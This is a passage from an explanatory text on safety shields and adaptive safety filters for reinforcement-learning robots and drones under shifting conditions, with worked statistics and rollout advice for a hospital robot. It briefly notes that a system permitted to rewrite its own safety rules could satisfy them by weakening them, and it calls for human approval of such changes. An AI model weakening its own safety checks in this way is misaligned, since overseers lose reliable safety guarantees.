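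These guarantees hold only if the model is correct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore estimate a range for each probability from samples and compute the shield for the worst values in the range. If braking fails in 20 of 100 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, so the shield would put the risk at the door at 2.9% instead of 2%. In their experiments, shields that used the single best estimate often missed the safety target when data were scarce. The cautious shields met it but earned less reward, and in one game there was at first too little data to build one. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and even 15 without a violation would leave an upper bound of 18% on the violation rate, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. The proof applies only if the samples come from the environment in which the robot runs, since the interval estimated on the dry floor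 doesn't include the 60% failure rate on the wet floor.

### Shields under changed dynamics

A shield can keep its model up to date by comparing predictions with what happens. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, did this for drones in changing wind. Their filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the drone is safe and negative when it is too close to an obstacle. In the simplest version, each command must satisfy

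$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k)$$

where x is the drone's state, k counts the steps, and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, a drone with a margin of 1 metre may come no closer than 0.8 metres in the next step. It therefore has to slow down as it approaches, and the margin never becomes negative if the predictions are right.

To keep the predictions accurate, the program stores thousands of candidate models with different winds, drag and payloads. At each step, it adds up each model's recent prediction errors and uses the model with the smallest total to check commands. A more cautious setting requires a command to be safe under every model that fits nearly as well. In the simulation, the program used errors from only the last five steps, or a tenth of a second, so it could stop relying on data from the old wind almost at once.

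In simulation, drones carrying an unknown payload flew between obstacles while the wind reversed three times. A safety filter with a fixed model kept 12 of 26 flights safe, and the adaptive filter kept all 26 safe. Three other adaptive filters kept between 62% and 88% of flights safe, but they were at a disadvantage because their models left out the payload's effect on the controls. Another filter, designed for the worst case, kept every flight safe but was useless because the drone climbed out of the arena and never returned. In a test with a real drone flying past an obstacle in wind from a fan, the drone broke the safety limit in 6 of 8 flights with the fixed model and in none of 8 with the adaptive one. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but 8 flights without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate as high as 31%.

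Sometimes the model omits a possibility, and updating its numbers can't fix that. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built shields from explicit logical rules. In one test, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together, so the original rules contradicted each other when they did. The adaptive system detected the broken assumption and rewrote the rules so that the pump must run at high water only if there is no methane. In the other test, a submarine in the game *Seaquest* began to use oxygen twice as fast as its shield assumed.

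The table compares fixed and adaptive shields in both sets of experiments:

| Test | What changed | Violations with a fixed model | Violations after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Wind and payload | 14 of 26 flights | 0 of 26 |
| Real drone | Wind | 6 of 8 flights | 0 of 8 |
| Mine pump | High water together with methane | 100% | 0% |
| Submarine | Faster oxygen use | 99% to 100% | 0% |

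The last two rows need care because Georgescu and colleagues scored every system against the repaired rules. In *Seaquest*, the repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and relaxed only some goals about reaching divers. In the mine, it relaxed the rule against flooding. That is probably the right choice when the alternative is an explosion, but a person should approve it, because a system that is allowed to rewrite its own safety rules can always comply perfectly by weakening them enough. Logical rules help here because a person can read exactly what changed.

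Adaptation also depends on detecting when the model's predictions are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and suddenly moved 50% faster than its learned model predicted. One existing safety filter measured disagreement among several predictors, and another measured inconsistency in its own safety estimates. Both measures stayed low, and the car crashed under both filters. Cao and Bansal's filter measures the gap between the predicted and observed states. When the gap grows, the filter covers a wider range of possible states and chooses an action based on the worst of them. With this filter, the car turned away in time.

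They also ran 480 trials with a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. However, the filter has no formal safety guarantee, and it reacts only after a prediction has failed. A hospital robot using it would become more careful only after reaching the wet patch.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do prove a limit, though a loose one. Their shield infers hidden properties such as friction and mass from recent movements, and adds a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors. In the long run, the share of unsafe steps is at most

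$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta)$$

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε̄ is the share of steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With δ at 2%, as in their experiments, and no safe action on 10% of steps, the bound is 11.8%. Even if a safe action always exists, it allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. The shield also spends the first 100 steps of each episode measuring its errors, before it applies the margin.

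This shield, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods in simulations with friction, mass and gravity outside the training range. But Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when conditions are more extreme than those in the data behind the shield. They recommend stress-testing with rare events and using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

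An outdated safety filter can be worse than none. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), the policy had fewer safe runs with a filter trained in advance and left fixed than with no filter, in both tasks. Updating the filter during use increased the number of safe runs. After any adjustment, the hospital should therefore test the robot both with its shield on and with it off.

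### Gradual release and a safe fallback

Violations often come in bursts. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports them when an agent meets unfamiliar conditions, and proposes treating ordinary adaptation as unsafe if the predicted change is larger than the agent has shown it can recover from. In that case, the system needs tighter limits or a shield before it continues. A monthly average could hide a burst, so the hospital should track violations over a short moving window during the release.

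The hospital could test E first in an empty corridor at night, then on one robot in one ward with a nurse walking beside it, before adding more robots. It should write the stopping rule before the trial starts, when nobody is tempted to explain away bad results. Any injury should stop the trial, as should four bumps in the first three days. A policy exactly at the limit of 0.3 bumps a day would reach four only about 1% of the time, while one that averages two a day would do so about 85% of the time. Staff should also record how often the shield intervenes, because a sudden rise may reveal a change before anyone gets hurt.

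When a trial stops, something has to replace E. Software teams usually restore the previous version, but here that is B, which causes 4 bumps a day on the wet floor. The drone experiments show that a bad fallback can be dangerous. When AL-Sunni and colleagues' program found no command that met the safety condition, it used the original controller's command, which steered the drone straight toward the goal. All 21 collisions with the competing adaptive filters happened after this switch.

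C is a better fallback than B, but at 0.5 bumps a day it still exceeds the new limit. The hospital could instead have the robot drive slowly to the nearest bay and park while staff carry the supplies. This also needs testing on the wet floor, because the robot could block a bed if it stops in a doorway or slide if it stops on a ramp.
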